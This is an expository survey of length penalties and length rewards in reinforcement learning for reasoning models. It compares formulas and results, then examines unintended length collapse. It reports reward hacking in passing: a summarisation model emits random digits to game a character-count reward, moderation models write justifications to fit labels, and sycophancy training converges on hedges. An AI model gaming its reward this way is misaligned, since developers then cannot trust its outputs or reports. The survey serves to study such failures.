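One of the earliest length terms comes from Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to the *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025), responses grew considerably during reinforcement learning. The growth improved results but made training and use expensive. The developers therefore compared each response's length $\ell$ with the shortest and longest responses to the same problem:

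$$\lambda = 0.5-\frac{\ell-\ell_{\min}}{\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}}$$

A correct response receives $\lambda$, which runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest. A wrong response receives $\lambda$ if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The developers multiply this by a weight and add it to the reward for correctness. Because $\lambda$ depends on length relative to the group, it is +0.5 for the shortest response whether that response has 50 tokens or 5,000.

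Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, leave wrong answers alone:

$$R = c\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big),\qquad z=\frac{\ell-\text{mean length}}{\text{standard deviation of length}}$$

Here $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, or Bradley–Terry function, which lies between 0 and 1. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct responses to the same prompt. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, a correct response of average length scores 0.8. One that is a standard deviation longer scores 1 − 0.4 × $\sigma(1)$, or about 0.71, and one that is a standard deviation shorter scores about 0.89. Even an extremely long correct response scores above 0.6, so it always scores higher than a wrong one.

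Because $z$ is relative, this formula does not penalise solutions to hard problems just for being longer than solutions to easy ones. But correct answers of 990, 1,000 and 1,010 tokens get the same three scores as answers of 500, 1,000 and 1,500. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) objects to this loss of information and uses the factor $1+\alpha/\ell^{\gamma}$, which depends on absolute length. With $\alpha$ = 100 and $\gamma$ = 1, cutting a response from 200 tokens to 100 raises the factor from 1.5 to 2, while cutting from 4,000 to 2,000 raises it only from 1.025 to 1.05. Most of the pressure to shorten responses therefore falls on questions that already get short ones, which are usually the easy questions.

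A length term can also aim at a target. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add an instruction such as "Think for 2,000 tokens" to each prompt and use the reward

$$R = c - 0.0003\,|\ell_{\text{target}}-\ell|$$

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens costs 0.3, whether the response is too long or too short and whether it is right or wrong. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number in the prompt as a budget:

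$$R=c\cdot\mathrm{clip}\big(\alpha(\ell_{\text{target}}-\ell)+0.5,\;0,\;1\big)$$

A correct answer scores 0.5 if it uses exactly its token budget, more if it is shorter and less if it is longer. A wrong answer always scores 0.

A cosine reward moves the score along half a cosine wave, from $r_0$ at length zero to $r_L$ at the length limit $L$:

$$R=r_L+\tfrac12\,(r_0-r_L)\big(1+\cos(\pi\ell/L)\big)$$

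For a cosine reward, developers choose the scores at zero length and at the length limit, with one pair for correct answers and another for wrong ones. If the score for correct answers falls from 1 to 0.5, it is 0.93 a quarter of the way to the limit, 0.75 halfway and 0.57 at three quarters. For wrong answers the score can rise with length instead, so that a long failed attempt is penalised less than a short one. This assumes that a model that failed should have thought for longer. Kimi k1.5's formula, by contrast, discourages long failures. The survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) presents the cosine reward as a way to stabilise the growth of reasoning. When Li, Chen and colleagues tried linear and cosine length rewards within their own method, the cosine version tended to give higher accuracy and longer reasoning.

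DAPO's penalty leaves most responses untouched. In the notation of Li, Lou and colleagues, who compare several length terms, it is

$$S=\begin{cases}0 & \ell\le \ell_T-\ell_C\\[2pt] \dfrac{\ell_T-\ell_C-\ell}{\ell_C} & \ell_T-\ell_C<\ell\le \ell_T\\[2pt] -1 & \ell>\ell_T\end{cases}$$

where $\ell_T$ is the length limit and $\ell_C$ the width of a window just below it. With a limit of 20,480 tokens and a window of 4,096, the penalty starts at 16,384 tokens, reaches −0.5 at 18,432 and −1 at the limit. It discourages responses that risk running out of room, and does nothing about ordinary wordiness.

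The table applies four of these formulas to six responses that Li, Chen and colleagues use as an example, and shows how much length changes each reward.

| Response | Kimi k1.5, weight 1 | Sigmoid, α = 0.4 | L1, target 3,000 | DAPO, limit 4,000, window 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | +0.50 | −0.11 | −0.30 | 0 |
| Correct, 2,500 tokens | +0.25 | −0.16 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Correct, 4,000 tokens | −0.50 | −0.32 | −0.30 | −1.00 |
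| Wrong, 2,800 tokens | 0 | 0 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Wrong, 3,200 tokens | −0.10 | 0 | −0.06 | −0.20 |
| Wrong, 3,800 tokens | −0.40 | 0 | −0.24 | −0.80 |

### Setting the length in the prompt

L1's reward lets users set a target length, which the other formulas do not. Aggarwal and Welleck trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for 700 steps with the exact-length reward, drawing targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens, and then for 120 steps with the budget version. Average length missed the target by about 3% on maths problems and by 20% to 40% on other kinds of task. Overshoots and undershoots cancel in these averages, so single responses may miss by more.

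The exact-length model was about one percentage point less accurate than the same base model trained with the same 4,000-token limit but no length term. L1-Max was as accurate as the model trained without a length term, often with as little as half the tokens of the exact-length model. Training also improved short reasoning. L1-Max averaged 46.2% on four maths tests with about 720 tokens per response, while an ordinary Qwen model of the same size averaged 41.0% with 752.

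### Why a small penalty may not stay small

Under GRPO, even a small $\alpha$ puts strong pressure on length whenever all the responses in a group are correct, because their rewards then differ only because of length.

The table applies the sigmoid formula to four correct responses of 200, 400, 600 and 800 tokens, with $\alpha$ at 0.4 and at 0.01. The last two columns show advantages without the division. Arora and Zanette compute these by subtracting the average reward of the other responses in the group from each response's reward.

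| Tokens | Reward, α = 0.4 | Reward, α = 0.01 | GRPO advantage, either α | No division, α = 0.4 | No division, α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.917 | 0.998 | +1.32 | +0.156 | +0.004 |
| 400 | 0.844 | 0.996 | +0.50 | +0.059 | +0.001 |
| 600 | 0.756 | 0.994 | −0.50 | −0.059 | −0.001 |
| 800 | 0.683 | 0.992 | −1.32 | −0.156 | −0.004 |

Arora and Zanette derive the same result for rewards spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. The mean is then $1-\alpha/2$ and the standard deviation $\alpha/\sqrt{12}$, so the shortest response has an advantage of

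$$\frac{1-(1-\alpha/2)}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3\approx 1.73$$

and $\alpha$ cancels out. When they tried the division in training, response length fell quickly and accuracy fell sharply with it. They skip the division for this reason. Kimi k1.5's algorithm also subtracts the mean reward without dividing by the standard deviation.

In a group with both correct and wrong answers, the reward gap between them makes up most of the standard deviation, so a small $\alpha$ keeps the length signal small. The problem therefore grows as the model improves and more groups become entirely correct.

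Without the division, the method worked well in short runs. Arora and Zanette trained 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 for 100 steps on 3,200 maths problems, sampling eight responses to each. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the larger model's responses on the MATH benchmark fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and its accuracy fell by 1%. With $\alpha$ = 0.2, its responses on AIME 2024 fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and its accuracy fell by 2%. Compared with a run at $\alpha$ = 0, this setting saved 77% of tokens on primary-school problems and 22% on AIME, so the savings were largest on easy problems. At $\alpha$ = 0.4, responses shortened faster and accuracy fell more.

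The run with $\alpha$ = 0 also shortened responses on MATH and AIME, so the penalty does not account for all of the reduction in length from the original model. Arora and Zanette also prove that the policy with the highest possible reward under their formula is as accurate as one trained for correctness alone. The proof assumes that the model can represent any distribution of responses and that a correct response is available for every prompt. It gives little evidence about a real network after 100 steps, so the case for the method rests on the measurements.

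### Correct answers with negative advantages

A length penalty can also push a correct but long answer below its group's average, and skipping the division doesn't prevent this. Li, Chen and colleagues show the effect with the six responses from the first table. Without a length term, each correct answer has an advantage of +1. With the sigmoid formula, the three correct answers score 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20. The 4,000-token answer, at 0.20, is below the group mean of about 0.26, so its advantage is −0.17 and training makes this correct answer less likely.

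Li, Chen and colleagues call this reversal the root cause of the accuracy lost to length penalties, but their example exaggerates it. Its scores correspond to $\alpha$ = 1, which Arora and Zanette's method excludes. With $\alpha$ = 0.4, the highest value Arora and Zanette tried, the same answer scores 0.68 against a mean of 0.40 and keeps a clearly positive advantage. Li, Chen and colleagues ran the method with $\alpha$ no higher than 0.2 and eight responses per prompt. Every correct answer then scores above 0.8, while a group with one wrong answer averages about 0.79. A correct answer can therefore fall below average only if all eight are correct, in which case some must fall below it because advantages sum to zero. At moderate settings, the reversal does occur, but almost entirely on problems the model has already mastered.

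Their remedy, Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization (DRPO), compares correct answers only with each other. Each correct response gets the weight

$$w=\frac{e^{(1-\ell/C)/\lambda}}{\text{average of the same expression over the correct responses}}$$

where $C$ is the maximum length and a smaller $\lambda$ favours brevity more strongly. With $C$ = 8,000 and $\lambda$ = 0.2, the three correct answers get weights of 1.49, 1.09 and 0.43. The longest one counts for less but still becomes more likely.

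On a 7-billion-parameter model, DRPO cut average length over four maths tests from 3,053 tokens to 1,502 and lowered accuracy by 2.6% in relative terms. Arora and Zanette's method cut length from 2,975 tokens to 1,841 and lowered accuracy by 7.1%. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, DRPO shortened responses to primary-school problems from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lowered accuracy by 1.1%. Accuracy fell more on harder problems.

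DRPO also replaces GRPO with a different underlying algorithm, so these results do not isolate the effect of separating correct answers from wrong ones. In a less favourable outside comparison, Nohara and colleagues tested DRPO against Arora and Zanette's method and a third penalty on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model, and found much the same relationship between length and accuracy under all three.

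### Penalties that start too early

Kimi k1.5's developers noticed that their length penalty could slow early training, so they first trained without it and switched it on later. In a separate phase called long2short, they took a checkpoint with a good balance of accuracy and length, then trained it with the penalty and a much lower maximum response length.

Yuan, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient RL Training for Reasoning Models via Length-Aware Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on logic puzzles, using Kimi k1.5's formula from the first step instead of delaying it. They tried weights from 1 down to 0.01, and responses rapidly shrank to almost nothing. Li, Lou and colleagues also report that training collapsed when they tried this formula.

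The formula's treatment of wrong answers may explain this. Early in training, many groups contain no correct response. The shorter wrong responses then get 0 and the longer ones a negative score, so the model can learn only from length. It learns to give short wrong answers, which leaves even less room for reasoning that might succeed. A penalty on correct answers alone has no effect in such groups, but *Think Right* (2025) found that it can still do harm elsewhere. In that paper's first experiments, simply favouring shorter responses drastically cut both length and accuracy, and the researchers switched to a smoother bonus that does not vanish for responses longer than the median.

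Yuan and colleagues' published paper, *Shorten After You're Right* (2026), uses a "lazy length penalty" that keeps Kimi k1.5's formula but adds three conditions.

- Only correct responses receive the length reward, and the shortest and longest lengths come from correct responses too.
- A correct response within a set distance of the shortest one, 200 tokens in the logic experiment, gets the full +0.5.
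- The length reward switches off whenever the accuracy of a training batch falls more than a set margin below the best so far. In the logic experiment the margin was 5 percentage points.

According to the published abstract, the third condition delays the length reward until accuracy improves steadily. As written, though, the rule can apply the reward from the first batch, which is by definition the best so far, and pauses it when accuracy slips.

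The table gives average accuracy and final response length in two of the four settings. ThinkPrune is a competing method that penalises correct responses longer than a fixed limit.

| Length term | Logic accuracy | Logic tokens | Maths accuracy | Maths tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 2,632 | 47.2% | 3,072 |
| Kimi k1.5's, from the start | 9% | 33 | 0% | 9 |
| Arora and Zanette's | 68% | 843 | 35.5% | 1,537 |
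| ThinkPrune | 76% | 793 | 45.8% | 1,621 |
| Lazy penalty | 93% | 535 | 48.0% | 1,700 |

The comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage, because Moonshot never used its formula from the start of training, and Arora and Zanette designed theirs for a short run on a finished reasoning model. The maths saving reported here is also the largest of three. Averaged over training, the lazy penalty cut response length by 33% in this setting, but by 12% and 21% in the other two. Accuracy stayed level or rose slightly in all three, which is still a good result for a change that needs no extra training stage.

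### Multiplying instead of subtracting

Restricting the penalty to correct answers works only if the reward says which answers are correct. A reward model gives a score on a continuous scale, and there is no obvious point at which to switch the penalty on. GR3, the method that Li, Lou and colleagues propose for such cases, multiplies the reward by a factor that shrinks with length:

$$R' = R\cdot\frac{1}{1+\alpha\,\ell/\bar\ell}$$

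where $\bar\ell$ is the average length in the group. With their chosen $\alpha$ of 0.33, the factor is 0.75 at average length, 0.86 at half that length and 0.60 at double. Halving an average-length response therefore adds about 0.10 to the reward if the response originally scored 0.9, but only 0.01 if it scored 0.1. With a subtracted penalty, both responses would gain the same amount, and a policy could raise its reward by writing short, bad answers. In Li, Lou and colleagues' tests, subtracting a penalty led to rapid shortening and a lower task reward at every strength they tried.

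The method needs rewards that are never negative, because shrinking a negative reward would make long responses look better. For the chat experiments, the researchers used a sigmoid to turn each reward-model score into a number between 0 and 1. They set $\alpha$ to the largest value at which a top-scoring response of average length almost always keeps a non-negative advantage. This condition can fail when every response in a group gets the top score, so they left those groups out of training.

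For rewards of 0 and 1, multiplying the reward by a length factor is the same as penalising only correct answers, which Arora and Zanette's formula already does. Yet in 800-step training runs, GR3 reached 88.7% accuracy on a 500-problem maths benchmark, while Arora and Zanette's formula reached 60.5% with $\alpha$ = 0.2 and 76.0% with $\alpha$ = 0.01. If these runs kept GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation, serious damage is expected even at such a small $\alpha$, because the division cancels $\alpha$ in groups where every answer is correct.

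The next table compares GR3 with ordinary GRPO and gives average token counts in brackets. The first four rows are for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and the last is for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that writes no separate reasoning.

| Test | Before training | GRPO | GR3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 52.4% (13,213) | 57.1% (11,079) | 60.1% (7,923) |
| AIME 2025 | 39.4% (14,032) | 44.7% (12,540) | 46.9% (8,582) |
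| MATH-500 | 92.1% (3,994) | 92.1% (5,006) | 94.0% (1,764) |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 37.7% (11,496) | 42.4% (10,956) | 41.6% (7,504) |
| Arena-Hard (chat) | 77.2 (1,171) | 90.6 (2,343) | 92.8 (1,178) |

The chat result matters most for models trained with reward models. GRPO doubled answer length, while GR3 scored slightly higher with almost no growth in length. The programming row shows a small loss, so "without trade-offs" in the paper's title is a little strong. Li, Lou and colleagues suggest that GR3 can beat GRPO because shorter responses concentrate the learning signal on the steps that matter, but they did not test that explanation separately.

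No single experiment has compared GR3, DRPO and lazy penalties, and their published length reductions come from different models, token limits and baselines. These figures do not cover refusals or honesty, which a length penalty may also affect.

### Accuracy peaks at an intermediate length

Choosing a method for shortening responses leaves open how short they should be. Nohara and colleagues trained families of models that differed only in the type or strength of the length penalty, using three base models, four maths benchmarks and two programming benchmarks. In many of the combinations tested, accuracy rose with average length, peaked and then levelled off or fell. All three penalty methods produced this curve on the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model, and it also appeared on both programming benchmarks.

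Two effects of longer reasoning that Nohara and colleagues measured explain the curve. The model's most common answer becomes more reliable, but its answers also scatter more around it. As responses get longer, the gain in reliability outweighs the scatter at first, but not later. On two of the three models, the answers from very short responses also scatter, because the model has not yet settled on one.

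Not every model shows this peak. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained without a penalty did as well as the best penalised version, or slightly better. Where a peak exists, its position depends on the model and the benchmark, so developers have to search for a suitable penalty strength. The curve also does not isolate the effect of length, because a stronger penalty changes how the model learns as well as how much it writes.

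### Rewards that backfired

If longer reasoning often accompanies better results, rewarding length directly might seem worth trying. Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Eliciting and Improving R1-like Reasoning Models*, did so in March 2025 with the reward

$$R = \frac{\ell}{L_{\max}} \pm 1$$

where the last term is +1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. A correct answer scores between 1 and 2 and a wrong one between −1 and 0, so length can never outweigh correctness. When all the responses to a problem are right, or all are wrong, length alone decides which score highest.

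The researchers had noticed that ordinary training might teach models to be brief, because a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model used about 7,000 tokens for its correct answers to AIME problems and 13,400 for its wrong ones. Besides the length reward, they tried training only on questions where correct answers were longer than wrong ones, learning from the longest correct and shortest wrong response, and leaving cut-off responses out of the updates. They also tried a bonus for words such as "wait", "verify" and "alternatively", capped at 20 per response.

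All of these approaches lengthened responses, and the direct length reward did so most. Accuracy fell significantly under every approach except the bonus for reasoning words. As responses grew longer, a smaller share finished within the token limit, and an unfinished response has no answer to mark. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the limit. Chen and colleagues conclude that length is a consequence of better reasoning and not its cause. Their results fit this conclusion, although the token limit makes them weaker evidence for it.

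The blog post *A brief example of reward hacking in GRPO* describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to write 20-character summaries of Reddit posts. The reward was minus the distance between the summary's character count and 20. Before training had covered 1% of the data, the model was responding to every prompt with random numbers until it reached its 256-token limit.

The likely cause is that the reward measured length in characters while the limit was set in tokens. Qwen's tokenizer gives each digit its own token, so 256 tokens of digits make 256 characters and score −236, while 256 tokens of English prose make roughly 1,000 characters and score about −980. The model could therefore cut characters quickly by switching to digits, without learning to stop. Once every response had the same length, all advantages were zero and the reward could no longer push the model towards 20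 characters. Only the KL penalty still had an effect, and it drew the model back towards its starting point without restoring any progress on the task. This was a single run with no reward for quality, and the post suggests several fixes, including a lower token limit and a judge that penalises incoherent text.

### Which developers report using length terms

Technical reports from 2025 and 2026 show that several companies have used length terms to train their own models. Besides Moonshot's length penalty for Kimi k1.5 and Tencent's penalties on overlong final answers, there are two clear cases.

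The South Korean company Naver used both of Aggarwal and Welleck's rewards, according to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025). It trained the model for about 300 steps with the exact-length reward, then about 100 with the budget version. To speed up learning, Naver replaced the original random targets with five fixed budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

The Chinese phone maker vivo penalised length only in correct responses, according to the *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025). It adjusted the strength of the penalty during training so that the effect would not fade too early. A separate rule multiplied the answer reward by 0.1 if a response repeated itself. The report states that average response length fell significantly.

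The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (JetBrains, 2026) describes a penalty closely related to a length term. It reduces the reward for correct responses in three tiers, according to how many words such as "wait", "actually" and "hmm" they contain. JetBrains added it to stop the non-reasoning version of the model from thinking aloud in its answers, and exempted the reasoning version's maths responses. Near the end of training, maths responses contained an average of 0.6 such words, compared with 7.3 in a run without the penalty. Per 1,000 characters, the figures were 0.21 and 0.75. These averages imply responses of very roughly 2,900 characters instead of 9,700, so the penalty probably shortened them by more than half.

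## When responses shrink although nobody asked for brevity

Length collapse is a sharp, unintended fall in response length. It can happen when the reward depends only on a label or a final answer, because the text before the answer then gets no reward of its own.

When the explanation earns no reward of its own, even a slight advantage for short responses is enough to remove it gradually. If long and short explanations led to the right label equally often, training would not consistently favour either. Suppose half of a model's responses have 50 words and are right 80% of the time, and the other half have 250 words and are right 78% of the time. In large groups the reward's standard deviation is about 0.41, so the short responses have an average advantage of about +0.025 and the long ones −0.025. With the same step size as in the earlier examples ($\eta$ = 0.1), each update multiplies the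 odds of a short response by about 1.005. After 300 updates, 81% of responses are short, and average length has fallen from 150 words to about 87. The two-point difference in accuracy could have a trivial cause, such as long responses breaking the required format more often.

### Explanations that earned nothing

*Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at Meta to judge whether online content breaks the company's rules. The model reads the policy and the content, reasons step by step and gives a true-or-false verdict. The researchers used GRPO without a KL penalty on Qwen models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. When the reward depended only on whether the verdict was correct, the reasoning shrank from about 250 words to fewer than 50, and some explanations had no real content left.

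As the explanations got shorter, automatic judges found fewer factual errors in them, but mainly because short explanations contain fewer statements. If one statement in ten is wrong, an explanation with ten statements has one error on average and an explanation with two has 0.2, even though the model is no more reliable. Liu, Lu and colleagues conclude that the model increasingly wrote justifications to fit the label instead of reasoning from the content.

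The loss formula may also have shortened the responses. The researchers followed GSPO in normalising over whole responses, and GSPO shortened responses considerably in the LUSPO experiments. A run with the same reward and a different loss formula would be needed to separate the two effects.

To fix this, they added a reward for keeping the reasoning within a target length range, and then another for its quality. For the quality reward, a judge checks the reasoning against a list of criteria, such as whether it correctly compares two profile pictures. The table shows the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on one moderation task, with uncertainty intervals in brackets.

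| Reward | Qwen3 8B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label and format | 0.49 (0.41–0.58) | 0.47 (0.40–0.55) |
| Plus target length | 0.49 (0.38–0.60) | 0.54 (0.44–0.63) |
| Plus quality of reasoning | 0.61 (0.51–0.71) | 0.60 (0.50–0.70) |

The length reward did not help one model and may have helped the other. The quality reward improved both further, though the intervals overlap.

### Wrong answers that stop too soon

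Gulhane and Indurthi (2025), in *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, describe a similar decline in a model that answers questions about images, from the video-conferencing company Zoom. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 21,000 questions. A rule checked the answers that had a definite solution, and a reward model scored the rest. The accuracy reward rose during training while response length steadily fell. After reinforcement learning, the model often gave less complete answers than before, and this frequently made them less correct.

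Their remedy penalises only wrong responses that are shorter than the shortest correct response in the same group:

$$P_i=-\mathrm{clip}(\ell_{\min}-\ell_i,\;0,\;P_{\max})$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the length of the wrong response, $\ell_{\min}$ is the length of the shortest correct one, and $P_{\max}$ caps the penalty. If the correct responses have 120 and 200 tokens, a wrong response of 40 tokens is penalized but one of 150 tokens is not. Correct responses are not penalized for being short. Because $\ell_{\min}$ requires a correct response, the penalty cannot apply when the whole group is wrong, so it does not discourage short responses on the hardest questions.

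The penalty stabilised response length, but its effect on accuracy was mixed. Averaged over three training runs, scores rose on two of five benchmarks, from 41.9 to 44.5 and from 67.4 to 68.0, and fell on the other three. The average over all five stayed at 43.1.

### How a group of hedges stops learning

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) used GRPO with groups of four responses to train models to resist it. Each prompt included some evidence and an opinion from a user who claimed authority for it. In an early version without a minimum length, the policy converged on short, hedged responses. By step 400, responses averaged fewer than 60 tokens, and the KL divergence from the starting model had jumped to 0.74.

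The reward compares each response with the answer the model gave to the same evidence without pressure. One term rewards not contradicting that answer, and another rewards agreeing with it. When the evidence opposes the user, a third term adds points for agreeing with that answer and subtracts points for contradicting it. The reward also deducts points for hedging phrases and for endorsing the user's opinion. With every weight set to 1, three kinds of response to a user who is wrong would score roughly as follows.

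| Response | No contradiction | Agreement | Position | Deduction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the evidence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Hedges briefly | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Gives in to the user | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If a group contains two hedges and two responses that give in, the rewards are 0, 0, −2 and −2 and the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1, so training makes hedging more likely. Once all four responses hedge, every reward and advantage is 0, and learning stops even though a better response would score 3. The policy can move beyond hedging only if it happens to sample a better response.

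Mohsin and colleagues attribute the collapse to these equal rewards. Equal rewards explain why the policy got stuck, but not why it started to hedge, because GRPO gives a response no credit for resembling the others in its group. The middling score for hedging is a more likely cause. Nor do advantages always vanish when responses become nearly identical, because dividing by the standard deviation can turn noise in the scoring into full-strength updates. (Many implementations add a small constant to the standard deviation, which dampens very small differences.)

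The final version combined three fixes. Responses under 60 words got a reward of zero, a supervised warm-up first trained the model on answers it had given without pressure, and a KL coefficient of 0.2 kept it close to that starting point. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model then averaged about 271 tokens per response, with a KL divergence of 0.004. On an outside benchmark, the model's rate of sycophantic answers when a user suggested a wrong answer fell from 72% to 55%.

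The researchers tested only the warm-up separately. Without it, the model's sycophancy score was 0.118 instead of 0.031, where lower is better. The warm-up alone raised the score from 0.030 to 0.143, so its benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning. The paper also defines one of its four main measures in two incompatible ways, so its exact figures may be unreliable.

### Reasoning that made the reference answer less likely

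Proofs and essays have no short answer to check, but training data often includes a reference answer. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, let the model write a chain of thought $z$ in response to a prompt $p$ and then measured how probable it found the reference answer $a^*$:

$$R=\log \pi(a^*\mid p,z)$$

The experiments used 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models, trained with a method related to GRPO that subtracts the average reward of the other responses from each response's reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. The lengths in the table count only the reasoning and a few formatting tokens.

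| Training data | Llama, before | Llama, after | Qwen, before | Qwen, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs | 474 | 9 | 226 | 5 |
| General instructions | 134 | 14 | 84 | 17 |
| Competition maths | 327 | 299 | 222 | 381 |

On proofs and general instructions, the reasoning almost disappeared. The models then predicted the reference answers about as well as models fine-tuned on those answers without any reasoning. Their predictions were still better than before training, so the harm was that they lost the reasoning and any benefit it might have brought. On maths problems, the reasoning shortened early in training and then recovered.

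Using the probability itself as the reward, instead of its logarithm, preserved the reasoning on proofs, but the models learned nothing. At the untrained Llama model's average log-probability of −1.29 per token, a 200-token proof has a log-probability of about −258, or a probability of about $10^{-112}$. Every response therefore gets practically the same reward, zero. Taking the logarithm restores the differences between rewards, including any that favour short reasoning.

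Such differences existed from the start. Kwiatkowski and colleagues sampled 1,000 chains of thought for each of 100 problems per dataset and found that, for the same problem, longer reasoning tended to make the reference answer less probable. When all the proof problems were pooled, the correlation between length and the answer's probability was slightly positive but close to zero, so it would not have predicted that responses would shrink. As with length bias in reward models, only the correlation among responses to the same prompt affects this kind of training.

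This explains the initial decline, but not why reasoning recovered on maths and never did on proofs. The researchers write that they have no complete explanation. Forcing the model to keep long chains of thought did not help, which counts against the idea that they just take longer to become useful. Another possibility, which the researchers did not test, is that a model can do the necessary computation internally while writing a long answer, so separate reasoning adds little.

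They tried three repairs. The first deducted points for every token below a minimum of 100 to 500, with the deduction set to roughly cancel what the model had gained by shortening. The second was a stronger KL penalty. Both preserved the reasoning but made the reference answers less probable. The third was a warm-up in which the model learned to predict reference answers after its own untrained reasoning. The reasoning then settled at 100 to 200 tokens, but results only matched ordinary fine-tuning. In earlier work that the paper cites, Tang and colleagues used a related reward and did beat fine-tuning, but they trained about ten times as long and with larger batches. The collapse may therefore depend partly on how much computation developers use for training.

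### What the repairs restore

Setting a minimum length is the easiest fix for shrinking responses, but it reliably restores only their length. *LenGuard-GPC* (2026), which concerns spatial reasoning, warns that if responses earn a flat bonus for exceeding a minimum, they may cluster just above it, with reasoning that is barely long enough. It proposes a bonus that grows in stages up to a second threshold and then stays constant.

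A minimum length can also fail because of how it combines with the other rewards. Giving short responses a reward of zero, as in the sycophancy study, discourages them only if longer responses score above zero. In the example with two hedges and two responses that give in, the short hedges already score 0, so the rule changes nothing. If all four responses are too short, they all score 0 and the model has no differences in reward to learn from. A deduction that grows with the number of missing words would avoid both problems.

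Starting reinforcement learning from a supervised fine-tuned model helped to preserve length in both the sycophancy and the likelihood experiments, but it does not make the preserved text true. In Meta's experiments, models trained this way kept a coherent structure but wrote more plausible explanations that the policy did not support.

A stronger KL penalty limits both wanted and unwanted changes to the model. Mohsin and colleagues needed one to avoid collapse, while Meta's researchers had dropped the penalty because their models performed better without it.

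Rewarding the explanation itself addresses the cause most directly, and in Meta's experiments it helped more consistently than a length target. However, it requires a judge for every response and can make responses too long. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, answer-only training had shortened responses almost to nothing. The paper uses a judge to score the reasoning against several criteria, which favours detail, and a linear penalty to discourage excess length, and it reports that length then stabilised. The judge also writes harder criteria as the model improves and discards any that the eight responses in a group all pass or all fail, because these add nothing to the advantages.

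### Telling collapse from useful shortening

Shorter responses can be an improvement. In *CodeReasoner* (2025), instruction tuning left a model trained to reason about program code with long, repetitive reasoning, and about 35% of its responses hit the length limit when reinforcement learning began. Responses then became shorter while the average reward rose from 0.6 to 1.8, because fewer of them were cut off at the limit.

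*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) reports a safety experiment in which some shortened answers were judged worse than the original model's and others were not. On harmless prompts, the basic reward checked only whether the model refused, so a thin answer earned as much as a thorough one. In two runs, the average length of a Llama model's answers to ordinary instructions fell from 444 tokens to 183 and 283, and a language-model judge preferred them to the original model's answers only 23% and 34% of the time. Adding a helpfulness term to the reward raised these win rates to 59% and 53%, though the answers were still shorter than the original model's. For a Qwen model, whose answers had shrunk from 432 tokens to 171 and 221, the same term raised the win rates only to 44% and 47%.

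A working definition therefore needs a measure of quality as well as length. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) counts a run as collapsed when reasoning falls below a set length, such as 500 tokens on a maths benchmark, and accuracy stays at least 5% below its peak for 200 steps. The paper uses this definition to study intended shortening, but it also applies when nobody asked for brevity. Two of the paper's runs, with the same reward but different random seeds, started from 88.8% accuracy and 5,553 tokens.

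| Step | Stable run | Collapsed run |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 88.6%, 4,678 tokens | 87.8%, 2,778 tokens |
| 600 | 88.0%, 3,937 tokens | 80.6%, 1,634 tokens |
| 1,200 | 84.4%, 2,255 tokens | 59.6%, 591 tokens |

At step 400 the runs had almost equal accuracy, but the one that later collapsed was already producing much shorter responses. The researchers date its collapse to step 600, when responses still averaged 1,634 tokens, so a warning set at 500 tokens would have come too late. The speed of the decline in length was the better warning. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) also describes a run, trained on a single maths problem, in which responses shrank from 511 tokens to 46 by step 58 and accuracy dropped only afterwards.

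### What to monitor besides reward

The average reward can rise throughout a collapse, as it did at Zoom, so developers need other signals.

- The spread of rewards within groups shows how much the model can still learn from. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that should have been writing code edits of several lines but collapsed to four tokens within half an hour. Almost no attempt succeeded, and the spread of rewards showed the lost signal directly. A coarse reward makes this more likely. When Lee, Moon and colleagues reduced their safety score to pass or fail, 92% of the groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards.
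- Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) tested rewards for the model's own certainty, and responses shrank from about 7,300 tokens to between 731 and 1,049 within 100 steps. Entropy fell from 1.05 to between 0.10 and 0.21, and repetition increased at least 17-fold. With ordinary GRPO, length stayed near 5,300 tokens and entropy at 0.92.
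- Developers should track the lengths of the reasoning and the answer separately, and for correct and wrong responses, because an overall average could have missed the short wrong answers that Zoom's researchers penalised.
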